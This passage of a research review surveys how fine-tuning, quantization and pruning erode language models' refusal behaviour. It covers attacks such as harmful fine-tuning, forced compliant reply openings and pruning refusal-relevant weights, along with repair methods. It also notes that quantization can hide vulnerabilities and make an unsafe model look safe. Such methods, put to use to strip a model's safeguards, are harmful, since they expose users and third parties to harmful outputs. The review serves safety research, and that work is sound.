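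Refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability barely changed in most cases, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

Without any more training, starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. The second model still often gave harmful answers after the refusal phrase, so its problem went beyond the opening words.

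Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's representations of harm intact. The quick recovery of refusals fits this conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because ten examples could teach a model to refuse too much, and a reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal whatever the request was. In either case, the model would also refuse harmless requests.

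Quick recovery also doesn't mean that the original safety training survived. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. The ten examples may therefore have built a new link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, instead of repairing the old one.

### Does harmful data blur the distinction?

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on Alpaca, mixing in some harmful examples, and report that this blurred the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. With 5% harmful examples, the model's harmful score reached 40.4%, compared with 3.1% after training on Alpaca alone. They averaged the activations over all tokens and measured

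separability = distance between the two group averages ÷ average distance of a request from its own group's average

Separability fell in most layers after fine-tuning, and it fell further when the data contained more harmful examples. But separability is the distance between the group averages divided by a typical request's distance from its own group's average, and that second distance includes variation unrelated to harm. Suppose the averages are 4 apart, requests vary by 0.5 along the line between them, and variation in thousands of other directions puts a typical request 8 away from its group's average, so separability is 0.5. If fine-tuning adds unrelated variation and raises that distance to 10, separability falls to 0.4, but a linear classifier would separate the groups as well as before because they are still eight standard deviations apart along the line.

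Tan and colleagues also produced text directly from the activations of intermediate layers and counted refusals. In the original model, activations from about layer 20 onward led to refusals of nearly all harmful requests. After fine-tuning with more harmful data, refusals stayed below 20% even at layer 30. The researchers call this a loss of semantic separability, but the test measures only refusals, so a model that still distinguished harmful requests but no longer refused them would give the same result.

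Harmful data may well damage recognition in some way that harmless data does not. Even so, Cao and colleagues describe two earlier findings that suggest the failure is similar with both kinds of data. In one, fine-tuning on compliant answers to harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. In the other, Lee and colleagues found that a classifier applied just before the reply still mostly scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, although its old threshold no longer worked. Tan and colleagues' own repair also reuses classifiers from the original model, which would hardly help if harmful and harmless requests had become indistinguishable.

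### Does the refusal direction turn?

A refusal can fail because harmful requests move along a fixed direction or because the direction itself turns. *RefusalGuard* (2026) treats these as separate effects of fine-tuning. It represents refusal by a set of k directions and measures their turning as

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

B₀ and Bₜ contain the directions before and after fine-tuning, and the term between the bars is the sum of the cosines of the angles between the two sets. With one direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute cosine, so it is 0 if the direction hasn't turned and 1 if it has turned by a right angle. *RefusalGuard* also considers that harmful requests may stay inside the region that triggers refusals but end up near its edge, where a small further disturbance could push them out.

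Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Du and colleagues, which found that the refusal direction drifts over successive passes of benign fine-tuning. Their own results suggest that this drift explains only part of the loss. Just before the reply, the original classifier kept 38% of the separation, while a retrained one kept 67%. Roughly half of the lost separation had therefore moved to other directions, and a linear classifier could not recover the rest.

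### Compression and the refusal direction

Quantization barely changes the refusal direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the refusal directions of the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models before and after compression. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions was between 0.990 and 0.996 for both an 8-bit method and AWQ.

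Pruning half of the weights changed the direction much more. The researchers removed either the smallest weights or those chosen by Wanda, which ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their input. Wanda needs sample text, and they tried both Alpaca and a set of harmful requests with refusals. The last two columns give the ASR in percent, first for plain requests and then for requests with added text designed to defeat refusals.

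| Model | Pruning method | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests | With added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2 | Smallest weights | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

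Chhabra and Khalili argue that the changed direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their results support this only weakly. One version of Llama-2 had a cosine of 0.35, yet its ASR on plain requests rose by only one point. In both models, the Wanda version whose direction had changed less was more vulnerable to the added text. Chhabra and Khalili also did not report an ASR for the quantized models and relied on earlier work for the claim that these are safer.

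The low cosines may also exaggerate the change. For each model, Chhabra and Khalili chose the direction that controlled refusals best from all layers and template positions. In four of the five pruned models, it came from a different layer or position than in the original, and directions from different places can differ even within one unchanged model. In the fifth pruned model, the direction came from the same place as in the original, and the cosine was 0.90.

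Another experiment by Chhabra and Khalili suggests that pruned models still use the original direction to some extent. When they adjusted one layer's weights to strengthen that direction, the ASR on plain requests fell from 17% to about 10% in the Llama-2 version with a cosine of 0.35, and from 60% to about 48% in the version without its smallest weights.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* describes a similar contrast in models that process both images and text. Pruning rotated and weakened the models' internal features, while the features that remained after quantization were better aligned with the original features.

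A stable direction doesn't guarantee stable refusals. Kadadekar took four internal measurements of 11 AWQ and GPTQ models and their six uncompressed originals:

- **Refusal direction:** the cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model. GPTQ cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points, so refusals can collapse while the direction barely turns.
- **First-word entropy:** this measures how uncertain the model is about its first word. It did not distinguish dangerous versions from the others.
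- **Calibration drift:** changes in the model's confidence were no more informative.
- **Safety-associated neurons:** Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless requests. They took 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but the ratio was no higher in the dangerous versions.

With only 11 quantized models, these tests could have missed a moderate relationship. The cosine might also fail because it doesn't detect a shift that affects harmful and harmless requests equally. Suppose that, along the refusal direction, harmful requests average 1, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses anything above 0.5. If rounding lowers every score by 0.6, the averages become 0.4 and −0.6. Their difference is unchanged, so the cosine is still 1, but the model now answers the average harmful request. The cosine would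 also miss a smaller gap between the groups. Entropy has a similar weakness, because a model can be equally certain about opening with a refusal or with "Sure".

### Rounding can shift refusals either way

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two situations. In the first, the model had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens were already compliant. In the second, the model received prompts designed to get around refusals and wrote the reply from the start.

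When given the compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to a judge model. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger rise, 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote its own opening, 4-bit rounding lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

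Rounding also affected Llama and Qwen2.5-3B at different points in their replies. When Kaya forced Llama's replies to the same prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", the effect of rounding disappeared, so rounding had changed how Llama opened its replies. In Qwen2.5-3B, rounding changed what the model did after a compliant opening.

Kaya then replaced the rounding error with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed its effect, and applying half of the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, a little over half of the 10.3-point drop from the full error. Compliance changed roughly in proportion to the error. The curvature formula would not capture this, because it gives the same result for an error and its reverse. The effects of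 random errors tend to cancel out, but a particular rounding error can still shift compliance.

This experiment is better controlled than the earlier comparison with random noise, because it matches the size of the errors. It also suggests that 4-bit formats differ so much because each produces its own rounding error. The popular Q4_K_M format, for example, changed neither model's behavior noticeably. However, the shifts were seen in only two small models, and Kaya alone labeled the replies.

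Even 8-bit rounding changed the judge's label for 3% to 10% of requests in the test with compliant openings, although the overall rate barely moved. ConditionalFlip doesn't count changes toward refusal, so it may count some of this random change as lost safety.

Kaya also measured how far rounding moved activations along the refusal direction. It moved them in both models whose behavior changed, but it also moved them in other quantized versions whose behavior stayed the same. So neither the angle of the direction nor the average movement along it is a reliable substitute for testing whether a model refuses.

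### The first few words

Fine-tuning and quantization might both break safety training because of a weakness called shallow alignment. In a 2024 paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Later in the reply, the chat model's predictions differ little from the base model's.

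*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on. Bach and colleagues argue that this happens because the training signal is strong at early positions and fades at later ones, since the training loss has one term for each token and early tokens influence all later predictions. They mainly measured the resulting probabilities rather than the training signal, so the pattern is better established than the explanation.

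A simpler possible explanation is that training changes the first words of a refusal most because they are the least predictable. The gradient on the score of a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the gradient is 0.95. Once the reply has begun "I can't help", even a base model can easily predict the rest. If it gives a later word a probability of 95%, the gradient is 0.05, or 19 times smaller. Ordinary refusal data also contains no replies that begin to comply and then stop, so the model gets little training in switching to a refusal partway through.

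When alignment is shallow, a model's refusal depends heavily on how its reply begins. When Bach and colleagues forced a reply to begin with harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B continued it in 90.1% of cases and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 23.0%. Training the models to move away from the base model's preferences later in the reply reduced these rates to 14.8% and 0.5%.

The deeper training also reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning. After LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3.1 gave harmful replies 12.3% of the time with the deeper training and 25.3% without it. For Llama-2, the rates were 4.4% and 21.4%. Part of the damage may therefore occur because fine-tuning easily changes the opening of a reply, but deeper training did not prevent all of it. Bach and colleagues did not quantize the models they had trained this way, so their results don't show whether deeper training also protects against rounding.

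Quantized models open their refusals differently from the original models. Kadadekar compared the refusals that remained after quantization with those of the originals. Versions that had lost more refusals tended to use their most common opening less, vary their openings more and write longer refusals. The number of distinct openings per refusal correlated most strongly with lost refusals, at 0.78 in absolute value. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share of refusals fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

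Part of this relationship may be a counting effect. Suppose a model gives 100 refusals with 10 different openings, a ratio of 10%. If it later gives only 30 refusals with 8 openings, the ratio is 27%, even though it uses fewer openings. The other changes are harder to explain this way, so quantization probably disturbs how refusals begin. But those changes don't show that unstable openings cause the lost refusals.

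Kadadekar combined four of these features into a screening score. The score flagged all ten dangerous versions and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions low risk. Since Kadadekar tuned it on the same models, it may work less well on others. It also requires a set of replies to harmful requests, which an engineer could use to measure refusals directly.

### Does recognition survive in both cases?

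One hypothesis is that fine-tuning and compression both leave a model's recognition of harm intact but break the link between that recognition and the reply. This is probably right for benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that all 138 models distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request, while the later signal weakened along with refusals. Researchers have less evidence about harmful fine-tuning, but most of it supports the hypothesis too.

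For quantization, the hypothesis is plausible but largely untested. A stable refusal direction suggests that moderate rounding does not disrupt the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But the direction is usually measured in the template after the request, and its angle doesn't show whether individual requests remain well separated. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a protocol for comparing how models represent danger at different levels of precision. Researchers could also use Cao and colleagues' method, training classifiers on an uncompressed Llama-3.2-1B and applying them unchanged to its AWQ and GPTQ versions. If the separation held at the end of the request but shrank just before the reply, rounding would resemble benign fine-tuning. If it shrank at both positions, rounding would have damaged recognition of harmful requests as well.

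Even if fine-tuning and rounding break the same link, they do so in different ways. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers directly rewards helpful openings, which may be why it so consistently makes models more compliant. Rounding doesn't reward any particular response, and Kaya found that it can make a model refuse more.

Very coarse compression probably also damages the model's ability to recognize harmful requests. A model that can no longer write coherent text is unlikely to represent requests accurately, so ten safety examples would be much less likely to restore its refusals.

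## What happens when a model is both fine-tuned and compressed?

Many models are both fine-tuned and compressed. A company may fine-tune an open model for its own task and then quantize it to save memory, or fine-tune an already quantized model because the full-precision version doesn't fit on its hardware. If both changes weaken the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, the losses could compound. There is some evidence that the losses do compound, but in several tests ordinary quantization added little to the damage from harmful fine-tuning. Compression can even repair much of that damage if it moves the model back toward its state before fine-tuning.

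### When would two losses compound?

Let D be the change to the weights from fine-tuning and E the rounding error. If both are small, the curvature formula gives the safety loss from the two together:

safety loss ≈ ½DᵀFD + ½EᵀFE + DᵀFE

The first two terms are the losses that each change would cause alone, and the third is their interaction. Suppose refusals depend on one direction with curvature λ, fine-tuning moves the weights 1 unit along it, and rounding moves them 0.3 units. Alone, the two changes cause losses of 0.5λ and 0.045λ. If both changes point the same way, the weights move 1.3 units and the loss is 0.845λ, about 55% more than the sum. If they point in opposite directions, the weights move 0.7 units and the loss is 0.245λ, less than half the loss from fine-tuning alone.

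The damage from fine-tuning and compression compounds only if both changes push a shared weak point in the same direction. If compression's rounding errors are random, their interaction with fine-tuning averages out to zero.

The attack success rate (ASR) can still rise unevenly, because refusal seems to depend on a threshold. Suppose a model's refusal scores average 2 above the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, so it answers 2.3% of harmful requests. Suppose rounding then lowers every score by 0.5.

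- **Without fine-tuning:** rounding raises the ASR from 2.3% to 6.7%.
- **After mild fine-tuning that lowers scores by 1.5:** rounding raises it from 30.9% to 50%.
- **After strong fine-tuning that lowers scores by 4:** rounding raises it from 97.7% to 99.4%.

The same rounding error adds 4, 19 or 2 points, so a large combined loss doesn't prove that the changes reinforce each other inside the model. If a model has already lost nearly all its refusals, testing it can't show much compounding.

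### Fine-tuning a quantized model

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the strongest claim that the effects of compression and fine-tuning compound. It reports that quantized models lose their safety training substantially more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision models. It attributes this to rounding errors, which first change how safe the model is and then distort the path of fine-tuning.

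Both steps are easy to see in QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of frozen quantized weights, Q(W). An adapter normally starts at zero, so training begins from Q(W) instead of the original W. Any refusals lost to rounding are already gone before the first training step. The gradient is also different at the new starting point. If H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, then

gradient at Q(W) ≈ gradient at W + H·E

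Each step therefore goes in a slightly different direction than it would at full precision. This alone doesn't imply more damage, since the extra term could push the model toward refusing or away from it.

The paper's remedy, ExSQF, addresses each step separately. It initializes the adapter by combining the quantization error with a projection based on a safety matrix, which is meant to reduce the initial shift. After training, a refinement stage corrects deviations in the path. The paper reports that ExSQF restores safety better than even a full-precision defense and preserves performance on the intended task.

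A simpler adapter could start near −E to cancel the rounding error, but a small adapter can cancel very little of it. If the errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix were independent, an adapter of rank 8 could cancel less than 1% of the total squared error. It could do more for safety by correcting only the errors that affect refusals, which may be why ExSQF includes a safety projection.

Chen and colleagues found that 10 harmful examples did more damage to quantized Llama models than to the full-precision one. Going from full precision to 8 bits added 15 to 33 points to the ASR. As with benign data, going from 8 bits to 4 made little difference, adding only 2 to 6 points, although it makes an ordinary rounding grid about 18 times as coarse. Gemma-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Rounding error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and differences in how the methods train the model probably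 account for most of it, so these results are weak evidence of compounding.

A more direct comparison suggests the opposite. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat at full precision and on a version quantized with GPTQ. The training data combined 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones from a dialogue summary dataset. Le also tested two defenses, SafeLoRA and SPLoRA. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. All figures are percentages.

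| Training method | ASR, full precision | ASR, GPTQ | ROUGE-1, full precision | ROUGE-1, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 89.4 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.2 | 0.2 | 45.2 | 44.1 |
| SPLoRA | 0.4 | 0 | 42.7 | 42.9 |

With plain LoRA, the quantized model ended up slightly safer. The rates are consistent with a test of 520 requests, which would make the gap about 30 replies, more than the choice of requests would normally produce by chance. A second training run might still give a different gap. Both models also answered more than 80% of harmful requests, which left little room to see whether fine-tuning and compression compound.

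SafeLoRA compares the safety-trained model with its base model to find a safety subspace, a set of directions associated with safety. It then decides whether to project the adapter's weights onto that subspace based on how similar they are before and after projection. SPLoRA uses a different similarity measure to decide which adapter weights to remove or replace. Both methods change the adapter and leave the quantized weights as they are.

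Le suspects that a subspace computed at full precision may no longer fit a model after 4-bit rounding. In the initial results, however, the full-precision subspace worked equally well on both models. Le proposes computing a new subspace from the quantized weights and keeping the neurons most involved in refusal at higher precision, but has not yet tested either idea.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these near-perfect results. First, the table has no ROUGE score for the model before fine-tuning, so we can't rule out that the projection protected refusals by discarding most of the training. Second, when Tan and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on the same Llama model with other data, it lowered the average harmful score only from 37.3% to 30.5%. The projection's settings determine how much of the adapter it replaces, which might explain the difference.

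### Quantizing a fine-tuned model

When fine-tuning comes first, an ordinary quantizer is designed to reproduce the fine-tuned model, including any loss of refusals. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and two Llama-2 chat models. They fully fine-tuned each model on either 100 harmful examples or 10 identity-shifting ones, then quantized all the weights. GPT-4 graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5.

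Quantization made almost no difference. Across 16 comparisons, GPTQ changed the average grade by at most 0.08, and an 8-bit method changed it by at most 0.03. In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the average from 1.10 to 3.34, and it stayed at 3.34 after GPTQ. That average could have risen much further, so the ceiling that limits Le's comparison is less of a concern here.

The same result is evidence against the idea that rounding erases small changes to the weights, which *DAQ* (2026) applies to fine-tuning. If rounding did this throughout a model, GPTQ should have removed much of the harmful training. It didn't, which fits the earlier calculation that the combined effect of many small edits survives rounding.

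### Q-realign uses quantization as a repair

Tan and colleagues designed Q-realign to restore refusals while it quantizes a fine-tuned model. They begin with the original model, before any fine-tuning, and train a linear classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests. For a request with activations h, the classifier computes a score

z = w·h + b

which is positive on the harmful side of the boundary. The researchers then run a small set of requests through the fine-tuned model and adjust the quantizer's settings one layer at a time. The loss has a different form for each kind of request, where a hat marks a quantized value and z is computed from the quantized activations:

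- **Harmless request:** ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²
- **Harmful request:** λ·log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first part keeps the layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model, so the model still performs its intended task. The second pushes harmful requests across the boundary and further past it. With λ = 1, a harmful request adds 2.13 to the loss if its score is −2, 0.69 if it lies on the boundary and 0.05 if its score is 3.

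Q-realign learns how to shift and scale activations before rounding and where to cut off extreme weights, rather than training the weights directly. Without rounding, the shifting and scaling would cancel out exactly, so the method can change the model's behavior only by changing which errors quantization introduces. At 8 bits, rounding errors are small, so cutting off extreme weights probably has the larger effect.

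The adjustment used 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, with no examples of refusals. Tan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA training on Alpaca with different shares of harmful examples. The table gives the harmful score, here the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful reply. Q-realign used 8 bits for both weights and activations.

| Harmful share of training data | Fine-tuned model | After Q-realign |
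|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 8.7 |
| 15% | 48.1 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 51.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 37.3 | 7.6 |

Average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. In models trained on data with 10% harmful examples, the harmful score fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B, which lost 2.3 points of accuracy, and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 1.5 points.

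The improvement comes from the added safety objective, not from rounding. For the Llama model trained on 10% harmful data, reducing the share of harmful requests in the adjustment set from three quarters to half raised the harmful score from 8.7% to 15.8% at the same precision. If rounding itself repaired refusals, coarser weights should have helped, but 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations gave a score of 13.6%, which was worse than using 8 bits for both.

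The paper is inconsistent about whether its baseline, the plainly fine-tuned model, was quantized. The main text says that the other methods stayed in floating point, but an appendix says that the researchers quantized this model too. The discrepancy probably matters little, since 8-bit rounding hardly changed the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested.

A model can also get a low harmful score because it is broken. With 4-bit weights and activations, Q-realign reached a harmful score of 2.9%, but its accuracy on MMLU was 28.4%, close to guessing. Adjusting the quantizer on harmful requests alone also made the replies incoherent. Tan and colleagues recognize that neither result is a real gain in safety.

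It's less clear whether a repaired model refuses too much. The researchers measured usefulness with multiple-choice questions, movie-review classification and math problems, and a model could do well on all three while refusing harmless questions about medicines or locks. Like Q-realign, one existing method needs little compute. It leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it back when people use the model, which reduced the average harmful score to 12.7% without quantization.

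Q-realign's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require repeating or changing the fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Q-realign took 1.4 GPU-hours, compared with 14.5 for the fine-tuning.

### Compressing only the difference

A company that serves thousands of customized versions of one model can save memory by storing the original once and compressing only what each customer's fine-tuning changed. Liu, Sun and colleagues studied BitDelta, a method that reduces each change to a single bit:

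compressed model = original weights + γ × sign(fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The sign shows whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a weight, and γ is a scale shared by many weights. Suppose four weights changed by 0.004, −0.001, 0.0005 and −0.0025. BitDelta first sets γ to the average size of these changes, 0.002, and replaces them with 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. It then adjusts γ to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to those of the fine-tuned model on sample text.

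The original model here is the safety-trained chat model. BitDelta keeps its weights at full precision, so it distorts only the changes made by fine-tuning. Ordinary quantization rounds the sum of the original weights and those changes, so it can't treat the two differently.

The next table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness grade after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | All weights quantized with GPTQ | Difference reduced to 1 bit |
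|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.01 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 1.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.92 |

The method reversed almost all of the damage in Llama-2-7B and most of it in Llama-2-13B. It did much less for Mistral. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that Mistral was easier to corrupt because it relied on a safety prompt rather than safety training. Fine-tuning had barely changed Qwen2's grade on this test, so the method had little to repair.

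The paper also reports an ASR, defined as the share of replies graded above 3, but these figures are inconsistent with the average grades. The fine-tuned Llama-2-13B has a reported ASR of 26%, but even if all of those replies were graded 5 and the rest 3, the average would be 3.52, below the reported 3.69. At least one measure must differ from its description. Both measures fell sharply in the Llama models after compression, so the direction of the result is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

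Shrinking the change could explain part of the repair. If the changes follow a normal distribution, BitDelta's starting value of γ preserves about 64% of the movement in the original direction and adds some scattered error. The safety loss grows with the square of the movement, so 64% of the movement would cause only about 41% of the loss. If refusal depends on a threshold, that might be enough to restore many refusals, but it doesn't fully explain why so little harm remained in Llama-2-7B.

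The same mechanism can also remove harmless behavior. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to begin an answer with a fixed, harmless sentence whenever a request contained a certain phrase. Llama-2-7B did so 95% of the time after three passes over the data. GPTQ left the rate at 94%, but reducing the difference to 1 bit cut it to 9%. A customer who fine-tuned a model to use a particular format could lose that format in the same way.

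Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as bearable. They mostly measured it with TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, after training on harmful data or Alpaca. Much of that knowledge was already in the original model, which the method preserves. They also trained models on TriviaQA itself, which is a better test of whether useful training survives. One pass raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 54.3% to 65.0%, but the compressed version scored 57.3%. The researchers attribute this to numerical instability. The compressed Llama-2-7B, however, scored higher than the uncompressed one. Using 2 or 3 bits for the difference brought Llama-2-13B's TriviaQA accuracy close to normal, but slightly more attacks succeeded.

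*DAQ* is designed to do nearly the opposite. It chooses quantized weights that preserve the sign and direction of the changes made after pretraining, because these changes are small but important. If an engineer measures the changes from the pretrained base model, they include safety training, so *DAQ* might help protect it. But if a safety-trained chat model has undergone harmful fine-tuning and the engineer measures the changes from that original chat model, *DAQ* would protect the harmful training. The choice of reference model can therefore determine whether compression preserves the damage or removes it.

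### Pruning after harmful fine-tuning

Pruning can also repair a model after fine-tuning, as *Antidote* (2024) proposes. The method uses a separate dataset to score each of the fine-tuned model's weights by its importance for producing harmful content, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. How well other defenses work often depends on the learning rate or the number of training steps. *Antidote* is meant to avoid this dependence because it can remove harmful weights regardless of how they arose.

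This is the reverse of Wei and colleagues' experiment, which destroyed refusals by removing the weights most important for refusing. Pruning can thus weaken or restore safety, depending on which weights are removed. It is an imprecise repair, however, because a weight that contributes to harmful replies may also contribute to ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues say that one-step repairs like *Antidote* generally perform poorly under realistic attacks, but they did not include *Antidote* in their own comparison.

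### Does the order matter?

In principle, the order could matter because training can respond to errors already present in the model. If engineers quantize first, fine-tuning can compensate for rounding errors that hurt the new task, but it isn't directed at errors that affect only refusals unless the data includes refusals. If they quantize last, the final rounding error goes uncorrected, but it also can't affect the fine-tuning.

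The closest comparison of the two orders comes from two studies that used GPTQ on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples. Le quantized first and found an ASR 6 points lower than at full precision. Liu, Sun and colleagues quantized last and found no change in the average harmfulness grade. Quantization didn't add to the damage from fine-tuning in either order, but Le trained a LoRA on mixed data, while Liu, Sun and colleagues trained all the weights on harmful data alone. An experiment that isolates the order would use the same model, dataset and quantizer throughout, and would need fine-tuning mild enough to leave many refusals intact, so that extra damage is easiest to see.

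Quantization-aware training combines fine-tuning and compression. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that it tends to weaken safety, while results for post-training quantization are mixed. The training data may matter more than the timing of the rounding, since quantization-aware training often uses ordinary text without refusals. It also isn't always worse than post-training quantization. When Chen and colleagues tested 4-bit Llama-2 models, AWQ, with no training, gave an attack success rate of 17.4%, about the same as LLM-QAT after training on ordinary conversations, though QLoRA did much worse.

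Whether a model is fine-tuned before or after compression, a safety test of the full-precision model can't replace a test of the version people will use. Wee and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities stay hidden until a model is quantized, and someone could exploit this to make an unsafe model look safe.

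## Does a defense against one protect against the other?

Some defenses may protect against both, but the evidence is limited. In the closest comparison, plain extra safety training reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding in one Llama model but gave a similar model little protection against full fine-tuning. Researchers have tested most other defenses only against the change they were designed for.

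A developer can defend a model before release by strengthening its refusals. The other defenses alter the fine-tuning, alter the compression or repair the model afterward, so they help only if whoever changes the model chooses to use them.

### More safety training

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 100 more steps on 800 examples from a safety dataset, then applied a further refinement. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, measured with Llama Guard 3.

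| Change to the model | Original | Extra safety training | Extra training and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.3 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 19.3 | 14.2 | 12.4 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the original model's attack success rate (ASR) by 10 points, but by less than 3 points after the extra training. The benefit was smaller when ASR was measured by searching for refusal phrases, with the increase falling from 9.5 points to 6.3. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits still raised ASR by 19 points after the extra training.

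Extra safety training protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much less when Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. The two experiments used different models, test requests and judges, but the difference is large.

This could be explained by a threshold, where a model refuses only if its refusal score is high enough. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with an average 2 above the threshold and a standard deviation of 1, and extra safety training raises the average to 3 above it. If rounding lowers every score by 1, the ASR is 15.9% without the extra training and 2.3% with it. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the ASR is 99.9% without it and 97.7% with it. The extra training therefore helps when scores fall slightly, but a long enough fine-tuning run can still push most of them below the threshold.

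### Refining a model at shifted weights

The refinement that Liu and colleagues propose is meant to make refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights. Ordinary training computes the gradient at the current weights θ. The refinement instead draws a random direction v, measures the safety loss a small distance β to either side, and estimates the slope along v:

slope ≈ (loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)) ÷ 2β

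If the loss is 0.52 on one side and 0.48 on the other, and β is 0.001, the slope is 20. The method moves the weights against v in proportion to that slope. Its updates on average reduce the loss across the surrounding region, because it measures the loss only at shifted weights. Liu and colleagues did this for 10 steps, changing only the four layers that had raised the safety loss most when disturbed. The refinement added about 13% to the training time.

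They define the weakness that they want to reduce as

robustness gap = average loss at randomly shifted weights − loss at the current weights

One small enough step provably reduces this gap on average if the earlier training has fully converged, though 100 steps of training may not be enough to reach convergence. The gap is closely related to the earlier formula for random changes. Near a minimum, the gap is proportional to the total curvature.

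With 4-bit weights and activations, refinement cut the ASR from 25.0% to 17.7%, a difference of 22 replies on a test of 300 requests, or a little over two standard errors. Extra training steps alone don't seem to explain the benefit, since 10 more steps of ordinary training left a higher average ASR than 10 steps of refinement.

But the benefit probably does not come from lower curvature. A method that lowers the loss at randomly shifted weights should help most against random shifts. When Liu and colleagues refined every layer instead of four, the ASR with 4-bit weights fell from 8.3% to 5.7%, but with weight noise of σ = 2 the change made no difference on any of the three safety measures.

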